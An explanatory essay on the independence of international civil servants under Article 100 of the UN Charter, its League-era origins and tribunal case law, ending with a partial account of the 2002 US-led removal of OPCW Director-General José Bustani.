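# The independence of international civil servants and the 2002 removal of the OPCW Director-General

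## What does Article 100 of the UN Charter ask of officials and of governments?

José Bustani of Brazil was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the worldwide treaty against chemical weapons. On 22 April 2002 its member states, at the urging of the United States, dismissed him three years before his term ended. In July 2003 an administrative tribunal in Geneva ruled the dismissal unlawful. Its *Judgment No. 2232* describes the independence of international civil servants as "an essential guarantee" for the officials and for the proper working of their organisations.

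An international civil servant is an official who works for an international organisation and may take instructions only from it. The best-known form of this rule is Article 100 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, reviewed the staff rules and codes of conduct of 35 organisations and concluded that the principle of independence is universally accepted, although organisations interpret and apply it inconsistently. The OPCW's version is nearly a copy of Article 100.

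### The two duties

Under paragraph 1 of Article 100, the UN's staff and the Secretary-General, who heads them, "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government or from any other authority" outside the organisation. They must also refrain from anything that might reflect on their position as "international officials responsible only to the Organization".

Article 100 bars officials from seeking instructions as well as receiving them, so an official who asks a ministry in their home country for guidance is as much at fault as one who obeys its order. "Any other authority" includes bodies other than governments, such as companies or political parties. The ban covers only official duties, and UN staff keep their private political and religious convictions. Each recruit signs a declaration of office, promising to accept no instructions from any government or other outside source and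 to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, reprints the declaration.

Officials who are responsible "only to the Organization" are still supervised. The staff answer to the Secretary-General, who answers to the UN's principal organs, where governments vote. Tavadian describes the usual understanding that a secretariat (the permanent staff of an organisation) carries out what the governing bodies decide and declines to follow the wishes of a single state. An order from one government therefore breaks the rule, but a decision that the members take together in the proper organ does not, at least on its face. Bustani's case is harder than a plain breach of Article 100 because his opponents acted through the OPCW's highest organ.

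Under paragraph 2, each UN member undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities". A government breaks this promise if it tries to influence an official, even if the official does not give way. The promise also covers a government's dealings with its own citizens on the staff, who are usually the easiest for it to reach. In Tavadian's view, each state owes this duty to all the other member states, since they set up the institution jointly. The Article sets no penalty for a breach.

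An early dispute showed how much the ban on instructions could cover. In 1952 and 1953 US authorities investigated the loyalty of Americans on the UN staff, in widely publicised hearings. Dag Hammarskjöld, who became Secretary-General in 1953, described the episode in an Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). He said the charges concerned a small number of people and rested largely on inference. The UN agreed to accept and weigh information from governments about its staff. It would not dismiss someone on a government's mere suspicion, or on a conclusion whose evidence the government withheld, because that would amount to receiving instructions. Washington, he said, recognised this principle in the procedures it then set up for passing on information. When he gave the lecture, the Soviet Union was accusing him of bias in the Congo crisis, and he was defending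 his own office. Even so, his reading of Article 100 is the natural one, because a government that can have an official dismissed by asking has no need to give that official orders.

### From the telegraph bureau to San Francisco

Nineteenth-century governments set up permanent international offices to make shared technical systems run smoothly, and they hardly discussed independence. At a telegraph conference in Vienna in 1868, the Swiss delegate complained that national administrations were charging different rates for the same traffic because they were following, in good faith, the decisions of different conferences. The delegates created a permanent bureau, to be run by the Swiss telegraph administration. The Swiss postal administration ran the bureau of the postal union of 1874, and the US Secretary of State supervised the bureau that the American republics set up in Washington in 1890.

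Tavadian finds the change of attitude in the minutes of the Metre Conference, which met in Paris in 1875 to found a bureau of weights and measures. The German delegate said his government would take part only if the bureau was international and neutral. The conference placed it under a committee answerable to all the member states, and the bureau's director, rather than the French government, hired most of the staff.

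Germany's condition reflects the problem that Article 100 was later meant to solve. States that want to cooperate often distrust one another, and a common office can act as go-between only if each state believes that it is not secretly working for another. A ban on instructions did not solve this by itself. Staff of the International Institute of Agriculture, which dates from 1905, were also barred from taking instructions from their governments, yet 42 of the 53 were Italian and the Italian government in effect controlled the institute.

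The Covenant, the 1919 treaty that founded the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, did not mention the independence of officials. An early plan provided for nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country. Sir Eric Drummond, the British civil servant who became the League's first Secretary-General, instead secured a single staff responsible to him alone. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League's Council, wrote in a 1920 report that officials, once in post, are "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens" and serve only the League. The staff regulations of 1922 made this a rule and banned officials from seeking or receiving instructions from any other authority.

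But the staff regulation bound only the staff, and no League text barred governments from trying to influence them. From the late 1920s, German and Italian members of the secretariat began taking directions from their foreign ministries and leaking information to Berlin and Rome, according to Gram-Skjoldager in *From the League of Nations to the United Nations*. The League responded in 1932 with a written oath of loyalty, which again bound only the officials. The worst failure was that of the Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol, Drummond's French successor. In the summer of 1940, after the German invasion of France, he argued that the League could only "work hand in hand with Hitler" and expelled the British staff.

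The delegates who wrote the UN Charter at San Francisco in 1945 judged that the idea of an international staff had worked. They copied the League's ban on officials taking outside instructions almost word for word and adopted Article 100 unanimously. Because they put the ban in the founding treaty, an ordinary change of staff rules could not remove it. They also added a duty on governments not to try to influence officials. Tavadian notes that member states had never before made such a commitment. Hammarskjöld and Gram-Skjoldager both trace the addition to what the German and Italian governments had done in Geneva.

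At San Francisco in 1945, delegates rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General because so short a term might impair the holder's independence. A few months later, in the commission that prepared the UN's opening, a large majority voted down a plan to require the consent of a candidate's own government for each staff appointment. Its sponsor had argued that governments would trust the staff more if they had approved them. The majority thought the plan would let governments put pressure on the Secretary-General.

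The Charter also gave the UN Secretary-General a political role that Drummond never had, including the right to bring threats to peace before the Security Council. Critics asked how such a person could be neutral, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reportedly held that there are neutral countries but no neutral men. Hammarskjöld accepted that officials have convictions and that the UN's organs may give them tasks that require a controversial stand. But he read Article 100 as requiring that no national or group interest shape how they carry out those tasks. Under this reading, a government cannot prove a breach merely by showing that a decision went against it.

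### The same rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article 100 covers the UN's own staff. The OPCW is a separate organisation with its own treaty, members and budget, so the Charter does not protect its officials directly, and its treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, had to restate the rule. Paragraph 46 of the Convention's Article VIII bars the Director-General, the inspectors and the other staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside source. Paragraph 47 obliges every member state to respect the international character of their work and not to try to influence them.

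| Rule | Officials answer to | Duty on governments |
|---|---|---|
| League staff regulations, 1922 | The Secretary-General alone | None |
| United Nations Charter, Article 100, 1945 | The Organization | Not to seek to influence the staff |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII, paragraphs 46–47 | The Conference and the Executive Council | Not to seek to influence the staff |

The Charter and the Convention differ in substance only in the middle column. UN officials are responsible to "the Organization", a term broad enough for a Secretary-General to claim a loyalty higher than the wishes of the members. Hammarskjöld told the Security Council in 1956 that he must also be "a servant of the principles of the Charter". OPCW officials are responsible "only to the Conference and the Executive Council". Both bodies are made up of governments, so a Director-General who falls out with most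 of those governments has less room to claim a higher loyalty.

### How the OPCW works

The Conference of the States Parties is the OPCW's plenary body and principal organ, in which every member state has one vote. The Conference meets once a year, adopts the budget, oversees the other two organs and appoints the Director-General. Any member can force a special session if a third of the membership supports the request.

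The Conference elects the 41 member states of the Executive Council for two-year terms, with seats divided by region: nine for Africa, nine for Asia, five for Eastern Europe, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, ten for Western Europe and other states, and one that alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. The Council supervises the organisation's daily work and prepares the Conference's business. The Technical Secretariat is the staff, including the inspectors who check that states comply with the treaty.

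The two political bodies count votes differently. On matters of substance the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference must first try for consensus and wait 24 hours. If that fails, it decides by two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which excludes absent and abstaining states. If 100 states attend and 40 abstain, for example, 40 votes in favour are enough to carry a decision against 20. A proposal can therefore fail in the Council because too many members abstain, yet pass in the Conference with votes from only a minority of member states.

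The OPCW gets its money mainly from assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that member states must pay. It sets these shares using the UN's scale, adjusted for the difference in membership. A state that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the cause was beyond the state's control.

Under paragraph 43 of Article VIII, the Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. The article has no clause on ending a term early. The Director-General appoints the staff and answers to both bodies for how the Secretariat runs. Bustani took office on 13 May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation until 12 May 2005.

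### Why staff disputes go to an international tribunal

An OPCW inspector who loses a job cannot ordinarily sue the organisation in a Dutch court. Member states must grant the OPCW the immunities it needs for its work, and international organisations normally have immunity from lawsuits in national courts. Tavadian explains that immunity protects independence, because without it a government could use its judges to interfere in an organisation. Choosing which law to apply would also be awkward, since two inspectors in the same job would have different rights if each could invoke the law of his or her own country.

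Immunity alone would leave staff with nowhere to complain, and national courts tend to disregard an organisation's immunity if it offers no adequate remedy of its own. International organisations therefore use administrative tribunals, courts that settle disputes between an organisation and its staff under the employment contract, the staff rules and the general principles of international civil service law. The League of Nations set up the first such tribunal in the 1920s. Before that, its officials could appeal only to its Council, a body of governments. After the League dissolved, the tribunal was taken over by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a League-era body that became a UN agency.

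The ILO's tribunal also hears cases from other organisations that formally accept its authority. The OPCW did so on 2 July 1997 in a letter from Bustani, seven weeks after he became Director-General. Its staff normally go first to an internal Appeals Council and then to the tribunal in Geneva, which can set a decision aside and award compensation.

The Administrative Tribunal's judges can rule on decisions about individual officials but not on an organisation's policy. They had once declined to rule on a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's highest conference because the conference was acting as a legislature. Bustani's complaint was harder to classify because it concerned a vote by the OPCW's highest body to end one man's contract. The organisation's lawyers argued that the judges had no jurisdiction to hear it.

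## Where does the protection of Article 100 stop?

International officials must obey organs made up of government delegates. A government that may not give orders to the head of a secretariat can therefore still ask the other members to vote that person out of office. Neither the UN Charter nor the Chemical Weapons Convention has a clause on such a vote.

### Does a vote engineered by one state break the rule?

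The wording of Article 100 favours a state that seeks a vote to remove an organisation's head. Paragraph 1 bans instructions from authorities "external to the Organization", and a plenary body such as the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties is not external. Paragraph 2 bars governments from trying to influence officials, but a state that collects votes is trying to influence other governments, which is ordinary diplomacy. Tavadian borrows a distinction from the political scientist Inis Claude, who divided every international organisation into the secretariat, including its head, and the community of member states. Only the secretariat is supposed to be independent. Delegates vote in their national interest and are not expected to be neutral. Nearly every resolution has a sponsor that sought support for it, so few decisions would stand if one state's campaigning made a result unlawful.

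The purpose of the rule, however, supports extending its protection to dismissal by member states. Tavadian defines independence as officials having "nothing to lose by doing what is right". A Director-General who knows that one powerful government can assemble the votes for removal has a great deal to lose, and may comply with its wishes without ever receiving an instruction. Hammarskjöld's reasoning about the UN's American staff also supports this reading. If a Secretary-General who dismisses someone on a government's unsupported word is taking instructions, it would be strange if delegates could dismiss the Secretary-General on the same basis. The weak point in the analogy is that paragraph 1 binds the Secretary-General and the staff, and does not mention the delegates.

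The nearest precedent in Tavadian's survey is a 1968 judgment of the ILO Administrative Tribunal about a translator named Chadsey. A committee of national representatives had objected to giving him a permanent post at a UN agency. One of the countries explained that he had lost its nationality for refusing to do military service there. The agency told him it was following the committee's instructions. The judges nonetheless attributed the decision to one nation's objection and held that such a decision was incompatible with the organisation's independence from its members. But Chadsey was an ordinary employee and the committee was not the agency's plenary body, so the judgment does not settle what a full conference may do to the head of a secretariat.

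The most defensible answer is that a vote in the proper organ is not an outside instruction, whatever the delegates' motives, but the state that organised it may have broken paragraph 2 beforehand, for example by telling the official to resign or to change a decision under threat of removal. Even when an organ has the power to take a decision, it must follow the organisation's own law, including the contracts the organisation has signed. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, applied this last rule to the General Assembly in 1954, in a dispute that grew out of the American loyalty investigations.

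### The loyalty cases and the Court's opinion of 1954

While Trygve Lie of Norway, the first Secretary-General, was in office, US authorities began looking for communists among the Americans on his staff. He let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) work inside the UN building and question employees. A federal grand jury in New York summoned dozens of Americans. Some refused to testify, citing the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The US government asked Lie to dismiss them, and he dismissed twenty. The head of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, dismissed several more.

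Lie justified the dismissals by saying that staff who would not say whether they were engaged in subversive activities against the United States had committed a "fundamental breach" of the staff regulations. He did not say that he was acting on a government's wish, so a foreign ministry's demand formally became the organisation's own disciplinary decision. Tavadian is inclined to excuse him, since Congress was ready to go further. In January 1953 Senator McCarran introduced a bill under which an American who took a UN post without a loyalty clearance from the Attorney General risked five years in prison or a fine of $10,000. Brian Urquhart, a long-serving UN official, was more critical and noted that Hammarskjöld promptly withdrew the FBI's permission. In his Oxford lecture, Hammarskjöld presented the affair as the UN defending a principle and did not mention his predecessor's dismissals.

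The dismissed employees went to the administrative tribunals of the UN and the ILO, and both awarded substantial compensation. In the case of a UNESCO employee named Leff, the ILO judges reasoned that if the agency's head helped one state investigate a citizen's loyalty, and punished the citizen for resisting, he would have to do the same for all 72 member states. No official could then feel secure in matters of conscience.

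The UN had no money set aside for the awards, so the Secretary-General asked the member states for an extra appropriation. Some objected that they had neither authorised nor caused the expense. The General Assembly asked the Court whether it could refuse to pay. The Court answered in 1954 that the tribunal's final judgment bound the United Nations, and therefore the Assembly as one of its organs. The Assembly could not cancel a legal obligation to the organisation's staff, even by a properly conducted majority vote.

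That is the strongest authority against the view that a collective decision can never infringe an official's protection, but it has limits. The opinion was advisory, and the question was whether to honour a judgment already given. The Court did not say that the Assembly could never end an official's appointment, and the employees' remedy was money.

### The Soviet plan for three secretaries-general

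Member states can also change the office itself. In September 1960, while the UN was running a large military operation in the Congo, Khrushchev proposed to the General Assembly that the Secretary-General be replaced by three people, one each for the Western, socialist and neutral states, who would have had to agree before acting. The plan required an amendment to the Charter, and Article 100 could not have prevented the members from adopting one.

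Hammarskjöld's Oxford lecture of May 1961 was largely a reply to the plan, although he did not name it. He spoke instead of a lack of confidence in personal neutrality that led people to call for special constitutional controls over officials. He first argued that the delegates at San Francisco had rejected a cabinet system that would have split the Secretary-General's responsibilities among several people. They had also refused to have deputies elected in the same way as the Secretary-General, because such deputies would answer to the bodies that elected them.

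In its early years the UN had something close to the cabinet its founders had rejected. Under an agreement of the Preparatory Commission, the major powers and regional groups nominated eight Assistant Secretaries-General and expected them to present their own side's views to the Secretary-General. Oscar Schachter, the legal adviser who helped Hammarskjöld prepare the lecture, later wrote that everyone "conveniently ignored" how badly this fitted Article 100. Hammarskjöld abolished the arrangement in 1953.

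### Can an official be neutral without being passive?

The harder part of the lecture concerned what neutrality means once an official has to act. League officials could avoid controversy by keeping to administration. Drummond, for example, never addressed the League's Assembly. Article 98 of the Charter removed that option by letting the UN's organs give the Secretary-General political tasks.

Hammarskjöld used the Congo to illustrate the consequences. In July 1960 the Security Council authorised him, in a single paragraph, to give the Congolese government military assistance in consultation with that government. The government then split into rival authorities, each claiming to be lawful and each backed by different UN members. Anything he did would favour one side, and so would doing nothing. He repeatedly asked the Council for guidance, but often no majority existed for any particular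 answer. Critics suggested that he should stop until the members agreed. He replied that the original resolution remained in force, and that he had no legal right to drop it just because some members disliked how he was carrying it out.

For Hammarskjöld, neutrality therefore depended on the reasons for an action. To limit personal judgment, the official should look to the Charter, the law that states have accepted and earlier resolutions, consult the member states' missions, and report as fully as possible. Hammarskjöld also set up advisory committees of governments for the Congo and for the UN force in Egypt, with members from opposing political camps. Any judgment still left to the official was a matter of conscience, and he compared the official to a judge, who has private sympathies but must keep them out of the verdict.

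The objection, which the American columnist Walter Lippmann drew from his interview with Khrushchev, was that nobody can do this. Two weeks after the lecture, Hammarskjöld conceded part of it at a press conference. He said there might be no neutral man, but a man of integrity could still carry out "neutral actions".

The objectors can cite many examples from the secretariat's history. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who was a UN Under-Secretary-General from 1973 to 1978, wrote after defecting to the United States that he had used the post to place Soviet intelligence officers on the staff and to pass information to Moscow. In 2017 Wu Hongbo, the Chinese head of the UN's economic and social department, had a Uighur activist expelled from a UN forum despite the activist's valid invitation. Wu later defended the expulsion on Chinese state television as protecting his country's interests.

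Both men, however, had come from their countries' diplomatic services. Tavadian reports a study of two UN humanitarian agencies by Valentina Mele, Simon Anderfuhren-Biget and Frédéric Varone, which found that people who work outside their own country gradually lose some of their national outlook. Locally recruited clerks were more exposed to pressure from a government than foreign managers with political duties. This partly supports Hammarskjöld, since outlook seems to depend in part on working conditions that an organisation can control. But his test concerns an official's motives, which governments cannot see. They can judge only the results, and a neutral decision may look the same as a biased one.

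### Appointment and renewal

The founders of the UN deliberately left governments in control of who becomes Secretary-General. Some delegates at San Francisco wanted to remove the Security Council, and therefore the five permanent members' veto, from the selection. The conference refused because it thought a post with political duties needed the great powers' agreement. It wanted the Secretary-General to be safe from pressure once in office. That protection is weaker for someone who hopes to be reappointed, because governments are free to refuse a second term, as the United States did with Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996.

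Governments have also kept some posts lower down for their own nationals. In 1997 the General Assembly repeated that no state should have a monopoly on a senior post. Yet the head of UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, has always been an American, and the head of peacekeeping has been French since 1997.

Ordinary staff can challenge government interference before a tribunal, a remedy that secretaries-general lack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once required applicants for a vacancy to have their government's endorsement, and it turned down Umar, a Pakistani employee whose government would not endorse him. The ILO tribunal ruled in 1998 that letting a member state veto an appointment meant receiving instructions from outside. In 2012 a UN tribunal found a breach of Article 100 in the case of Diop, whom the UN's drugs and crime office had let go after Mali's justice minister complained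 of his work without giving any facts.

In both cases the judges reviewed a decision by management. When governments choose the head of an organisation, they do not have to give reasons, and a candidate who loses the vote has no management decision to challenge.

### Officials on loan: the Yakimetz case

Secondment is the loan of a national official to an international organisation for a fixed period, with a government job waiting at the end. The body that prepared the UN's opening in 1945 warned that such people could not be expected to put the international interest fully first while they depended on their governments for their future. Hammarskjöld thought a modest number of seconded officials useful, especially for diplomatic or technical tasks, but saw a serious danger if officials on short appointments made up more than about a third of the staff. During the Cold War, secondment was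 the only way a Soviet citizen could work for the UN secretariat.

Yakimetz, a Soviet translator, joined the UN on a five-year secondment in 1977, and his contract was later extended to 26 December 1983. He learned that Moscow was thinking of replacing him, applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from the Soviet foreign ministry. He then asked the UN for a career appointment. The General Assembly had resolved that staff with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration" for such appointments. The UN refused him, and its Administrative Tribunal upheld the refusal. It held that a secondment is an agreement between the official, the government and the organisation, which the official alone cannot turn into something else.

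A UN committee that reviewed the tribunal's judgments referred the case to the International Court of Justice, which gave its opinion in May 1987. The UN's published survey of practice under Article 100 sets out the Court's reasoning. One of the Court's two questions was whether the tribunal had failed to decide if the law prevented the UN from keeping Yakimetz after his contract ended. The judges found unanimously that the tribunal had decided, though only by implication, that the Secretary-General was legally free to keep him but not obliged to.

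The other question was whether the tribunal had misread the Charter. The majority saw no error, because the tribunal had not found that the Secretary-General let Soviet wishes prevail over the UN's interests. Judges Schwebel, Jennings and Evensen dissented. They thought the Secretary-General had never given Yakimetz's application reasonable consideration, and they saw the outcome as a challenge to the independence of the international civil service. The tribunal had also mentioned a widely held belief that people who break with their own country no longer qualify for UN employment. The Court pointed out that this was only the opinion of some delegates in 1953 and that the Assembly had never adopted it. Judge Ago, writing separately, thought the belief incompatible with paragraph 2 of Article 100.

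Other officials have won cases with similar facts. Rosescu, a Romanian, persuaded the ILO tribunal in 1980 that the IAEA had dropped him merely because his government wanted it to. Three Chinese officials on secondment won before the UN tribunal in 1990. One of them, Qiu, had resigned from Chinese government service in the hope of staying at the UN, which refused to keep him after Beijing objected. Judges allow the head of an organisation to ask a government for its view, but not to treat the answer as final. In practice, it is harder to prove that an executive head gave way to a government if he recorded reasons of his own than if he simply cited the government's letter.

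Secondment remains common at NATO, Interpol and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, all of which can end a secondment when the sending country asks. The OPCW limits how long its staff may serve, so its officials must also think about their next employer, which for a weapons specialist may well be a government.

### Money

Article 100 does not mention contributions. An OPCW member loses its vote only when it is two full years in arrears, so a large contributor can withhold money for many months and still vote, while the secretariat struggles to pay salaries. If the contributor says it will pay only if a particular official leaves, as the United States did at the OPCW in 2002, the threat looks very much like an attempt to influence the staff. A breach is much harder to prove if the contributor complains only of waste and poor management, although the pressure is the same.

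The Court's 1954 opinion is of little use here because, although it barred the General Assembly from refusing, as a body, to honour an award, it provided no way to collect from a state that would not pay.

Voluntary funding creates a similar dependence lower in the organisation. Tavadian gives the example of an employee working on a project that one country funds. If the donor withdraws, the organisation may abolish the post, so the employee has a strong incentive to keep the donor happy. Tavadian blames the arrangement more than the employee.

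### A duty without a penalty

The Yakimetz case included complaints that a member state had put pressure on the Secretary-General. The Court said that the staff tribunal had no power to rule on a member state's conduct, even if it had evidence of a breach. The tribunals can therefore annul a decision that an organisation made under pressure, but they cannot rule against the government that applied the pressure.

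The official cannot sue that government either. Tavadian argues that officials normally have no standing to enforce the duties in paragraph 2 in national courts, because states owe those duties to the organisation and to one another. He regards this as a safeguard. If states and officials had direct legal claims against each other, a government could threaten its citizens on the staff with lawsuits. Under the present arrangement, the official deals only with the organisation as employer.

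The arrangement works when the head of the secretariat is willing to resist. In the early 1980s Burundi repeatedly asked the Secretary-General not to extend the contract of one of its citizens, Manirakiza, a senior official of the UN's economic commission for Africa. Burundi first claimed to need him at home, and later admitted that it objected to a political paper he had written. The Secretary-General found that the paper showed poor judgment but no misconduct, and kept him. When the head is the target, though, the person who should protest on the organisation's behalf is the one whose job is at stake, and the only higher authority is the body in which the hostile state is gathering votes.

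Organisations have occasionally devised their own sanctions. In 1987 the heads of the UN agencies agreed that if a country clearly violated an official's immunity by arresting him, and his agency could not protect him, the Secretary-General would ask all of them to suspend their programmes there, except for purely humanitarian work. The United Nations records no comparable step against states that interfered with staff in other ways, though the General Assembly called on governments to respect the rules. Suspending aid programmes would also have no effect on a rich country that receives no aid.

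### What independence covers today

The main guide for individual officials is the Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service. An advisory board of senior national administrators wrote the first version in 1954, soon after the loyalty investigations. It set out duties of integrity, loyalty to the organisation, independence and impartiality. It asked officials to follow the spirit as well as the letter of their oath against outside instructions. To remain impartial, they had to give up a private citizen's freedom to take sides publicly in a controversy. The text was not binding, but the UN later wrote its principles into the staff rules, and the tribunals have relied on it.

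The UN's 2016 edition of the Standards also covers payments between officials and their governments, which once went in both directions. Soviet and other Eastern European officials had to hand over much of their salaries to their governments. Those paid more than $1,000 typically gave up $500 plus nine-tenths of the amount above $1,000. West Germany, Japan and the United States topped up their citizens' pay. Under paragraph 51, officials should not accept payments from a government that are related to their assignment, whether before, during or after it. Governments should not offer such payments either, but the paragraph again sets no penalty for those that do.

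Tavadian attributes the inconsistency between organisations to the lack of an authoritative definition of independence. On his own fairly narrow account, an official lacks independence when outsiders influence how he does his official job. He treats theft and fraud as failures of integrity. He treats spying as mostly disloyalty, because a personnel officer who steals military secrets may still do his official job exactly as the organisation wishes.

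Independence does not free officials from the authority of their own superiors either. In 2009 Peter Galbraith, the American deputy head of the UN mission in Afghanistan, told a newspaper that he disagreed with his chief about how to handle fraud in the country's election. The Secretary-General ended his contract, and a UN tribunal upheld the decision because a mission needs a single policy and trust among those who run it. The tribunal was not asked to decide whether Galbraith was right about the fraud.

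Tavadian proposes that founding treaties prohibit governments from lobbying for or against particular candidates for office. If the ban also applied to removals, it would cover the campaign before a dismissal vote, which Article 100 covers only in part, if at all. It would still be unclear who could enforce the ban against a powerful member.

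## How was José Bustani removed from the OPCW in April 2002?

The United States tried three other ways to remove José Bustani before it succeeded. In early 2002, Brazil, his own country, refused to recall him, he refused to resign, and the OPCW's Executive Council did not pass a motion of no confidence. The United States then turned to the Conference of the States Parties, where each of the 145 members had a vote, and the Conference dismissed him on 22 April.

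### From reappointment to a demand that he leave

The United States had supported Bustani less than two years earlier. It had initiated his early reappointment by acclamation in May 2000, as he reminded Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, in a letter of 21 February 2002. Bustani later circulated this letter and others to the member states in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). Powell had written to him in February 2001 that the organisation's accomplishments were "very impressive", and in May 2001 the US representative publicly thanked him for his "tireless work".

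American officials disagreed about when the trouble began. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) quoted one who had noticed a "steady decline" in Bustani's performance after his re-election. Donald Mahley, the US representative, told the Conference in April that the Council had discussed management problems at almost all of its 28 meetings. About two-thirds of those meetings took place before Bustani's early re-election, which Washington had supported.

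According to the official who spoke to Brugger, the United States, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea contacted Brazil from late January 2002 to seek Bustani's departure. In Bustani's account, the Americans asked Brazil to "recall" him. Brazil replied that the request was inappropriate, that it was satisfied with his work and that it had no say in his future. Bustani said the approach violated the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to respect the international character of his office, and the request did treat him as a Brazilian official on loan, which he was not.

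On 18 February the deputy US representative in The Hague met separately with two members of Bustani's office. Bustani told Powell three days later that the American had said to each of them that Bustani had to leave within 30 days if he wanted to avoid damage to his reputation, and that otherwise the Council's March session would probably suffer. Bustani offered to go to Washington for talks, but said he could not "merely slip away" because one or a few members asked, since all the members had elected him.

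The first formal request that Bustani resign came on 28 February. The next day the deputy representative told him that the US government was asking all Council members' governments to support the demand. A State Department paper from early March listed about thirty complaints about his finances, his management and initiatives that the US government considered outside his remit. Bustani rejected the complaints and offered to let an independent body investigate his professional life, possibly with the help of the UN Secretary-General. He wrote that the United States had told the Council it would not accept the offer.

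Bustani also argued that the request to resign broke the Convention's ban on instructions, but that ban binds the Director-General, not governments. If his account of the February meetings is right, demanding that he leave under threat of public damage comes closer to breaking the governments' duty not to try to influence him.

### The vote of no confidence

The Executive Council met from 19 to 22 March. According to Bustani, the American motion of no confidence came on the opening day. The OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2002) records two Brazilian counter-proposals. Brazil first questioned whether the Council had the power to consider the motion. It then proposed that the Council's chairman and vice-chairmen, the Director-General and any interested member states review his activities and recommend ways to improve dialogue. Neither the Brazilian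 proposals nor the American motion received the required two-thirds majority.

Baroness Symons, a British minister, told the House of Lords that 17 states voted for the motion on 22 March, 5 voted against, 18 abstained and one was absent (Hansard, *Chemical Weapons*, 2002). The opponents were Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

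The motion won 17 votes to 5, but 18 abstentions left it short of the 28 votes it needed, two-thirds of all 41 members. Bustani wrote that 24 members had voted no or abstained, a figure that must include the one absent state.

Disarmament Diplomacy reported that the Council had passed the motion against Bustani, while the news agency AFP, in Dawn's *US fails to oust chief of C-arms agency*, reported that the Council had rejected it. Under the OPCW's rules, the motion had failed. A State Department spokesman nevertheless argued that the vote showed Bustani could no longer lead effectively and should resign. Even a successful motion would not have removed him, and Brugger described the motion as a political marker.

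### How the Conference came to meet

On the day of the failed vote, the United States asked for a special session of the Conference. The OPCW's *Provisional Agenda of the First Special Session* (2002) sets out the timetable. If a third of the members backed the request, the Director-General had to convene the session within 30 days of receiving it, so Bustani had to pass on a request for a meeting about his own dismissal and then call the meeting. The Secretariat notified the member states on 25 March, and the Council drew up the agenda three days later. By 9 April a third of the members had backed the request, and the session opened on 21 April, the last day the rule allowed.

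One agenda item was a decision "related to the tenure of the current Director-General", and another covered any further action on the Secretariat. On 2 April, Bustani complained that the United States had not supplied the explanatory memoranda that should have accompanied them. He wrote that governments were being asked to agree to a meeting without knowing the reasons for it.

Bustani's letter to the foreign ministers of states outside the Council also warned that abstentions would not protect him in the Conference as they had in the Council. Any government that wanted him to stay would have to vote against the motion. On 9 April, however, his assistant Gordon Vachon contradicted this by saying that a dismissal would need the support of two-thirds of the membership, which would have been 97 states.

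Bustani was also trying to avoid the session, as Mahley revealed on 21 April in a speech reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*. Mahley read out parts of a document that he said only Washington had received, on 5 April. In it, Bustani was prepared to appoint an American "freely chosen by the United States" as his deputy, replacing the Australian John Gee, whose term was about to end. The United States refused. The document reached the delegates through Bustani's chief opponent, and Mahley quoted it with several omissions. If the quotation is fair, it damages Bustani's position, because he was offering one government a senior post while asking the others to defend his independence. It does not affect whether the Conference had the power to dismiss him.

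### The session of 21 and 22 April

On 18 April, the United States submitted its draft decision to end Bustani's appointment, and the OPCW circulated it the next day, a Friday. The session opened late on Sunday afternoon, so governments had about two days, mostly over a weekend, to consider the text, although they had known for weeks what Washington wanted.

The OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002) listed 25 sponsors, including the United States, Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It proposed to end Bustani's appointment "effective immediately", stating that a "lack of confidence" in the Director-General endangered the organisation, but made no finding of misconduct. Because the Convention had no clause on dismissal, the sponsors relied on a general provision that allows the Conference to decide any question within the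 treaty's scope.

Mahley told the delegates that the problem went deeper than bookkeeping or management style, but that he would not go into great detail. Some delegations reportedly booed him. He said the United States was not trying to set a precedent. Bustani replied that the draft would set one, since any Director-General could then lose the post because one state, with or without other large contributors, had "lost confidence" in him. The OPCW's Legal Adviser had already concluded that the Convention did not allow an early dismissal.

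The cost of the decision caused a separate dispute. Under the OPCW's Financial Regulation 4.9, nobody may present a draft decision with financial implications to the Conference without an estimate from the Director-General and the Council's recommendations on it. Bustani declined to provide an estimate. In his *Note by the Director-General on the Requirements of Financial Regulation 4.9* (2002), he explained that the draft had arrived late and did not make the conditions of his removal clear, that the organisation's rules did not explain how to cost a step its Legal Adviser considered illegal, and that he would have been assessing a payment to himself. He left the matter to the Conference.

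If the Conference had applied the regulation strictly, Bustani could have blocked the vote by refusing to calculate the cost of his dismissal. The session's chairman, Heinrich Reimann of Switzerland, instead asked the ambassadors of Algeria, France and Sri Lanka to calculate it from the staff rules. They put the cost at €217,335.12, and the Conference accepted their report. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) contains no recommendation from the Council on this figure, although the regulation called for one. The three ambassadors' countries then abstained in the vote on the dismissal.

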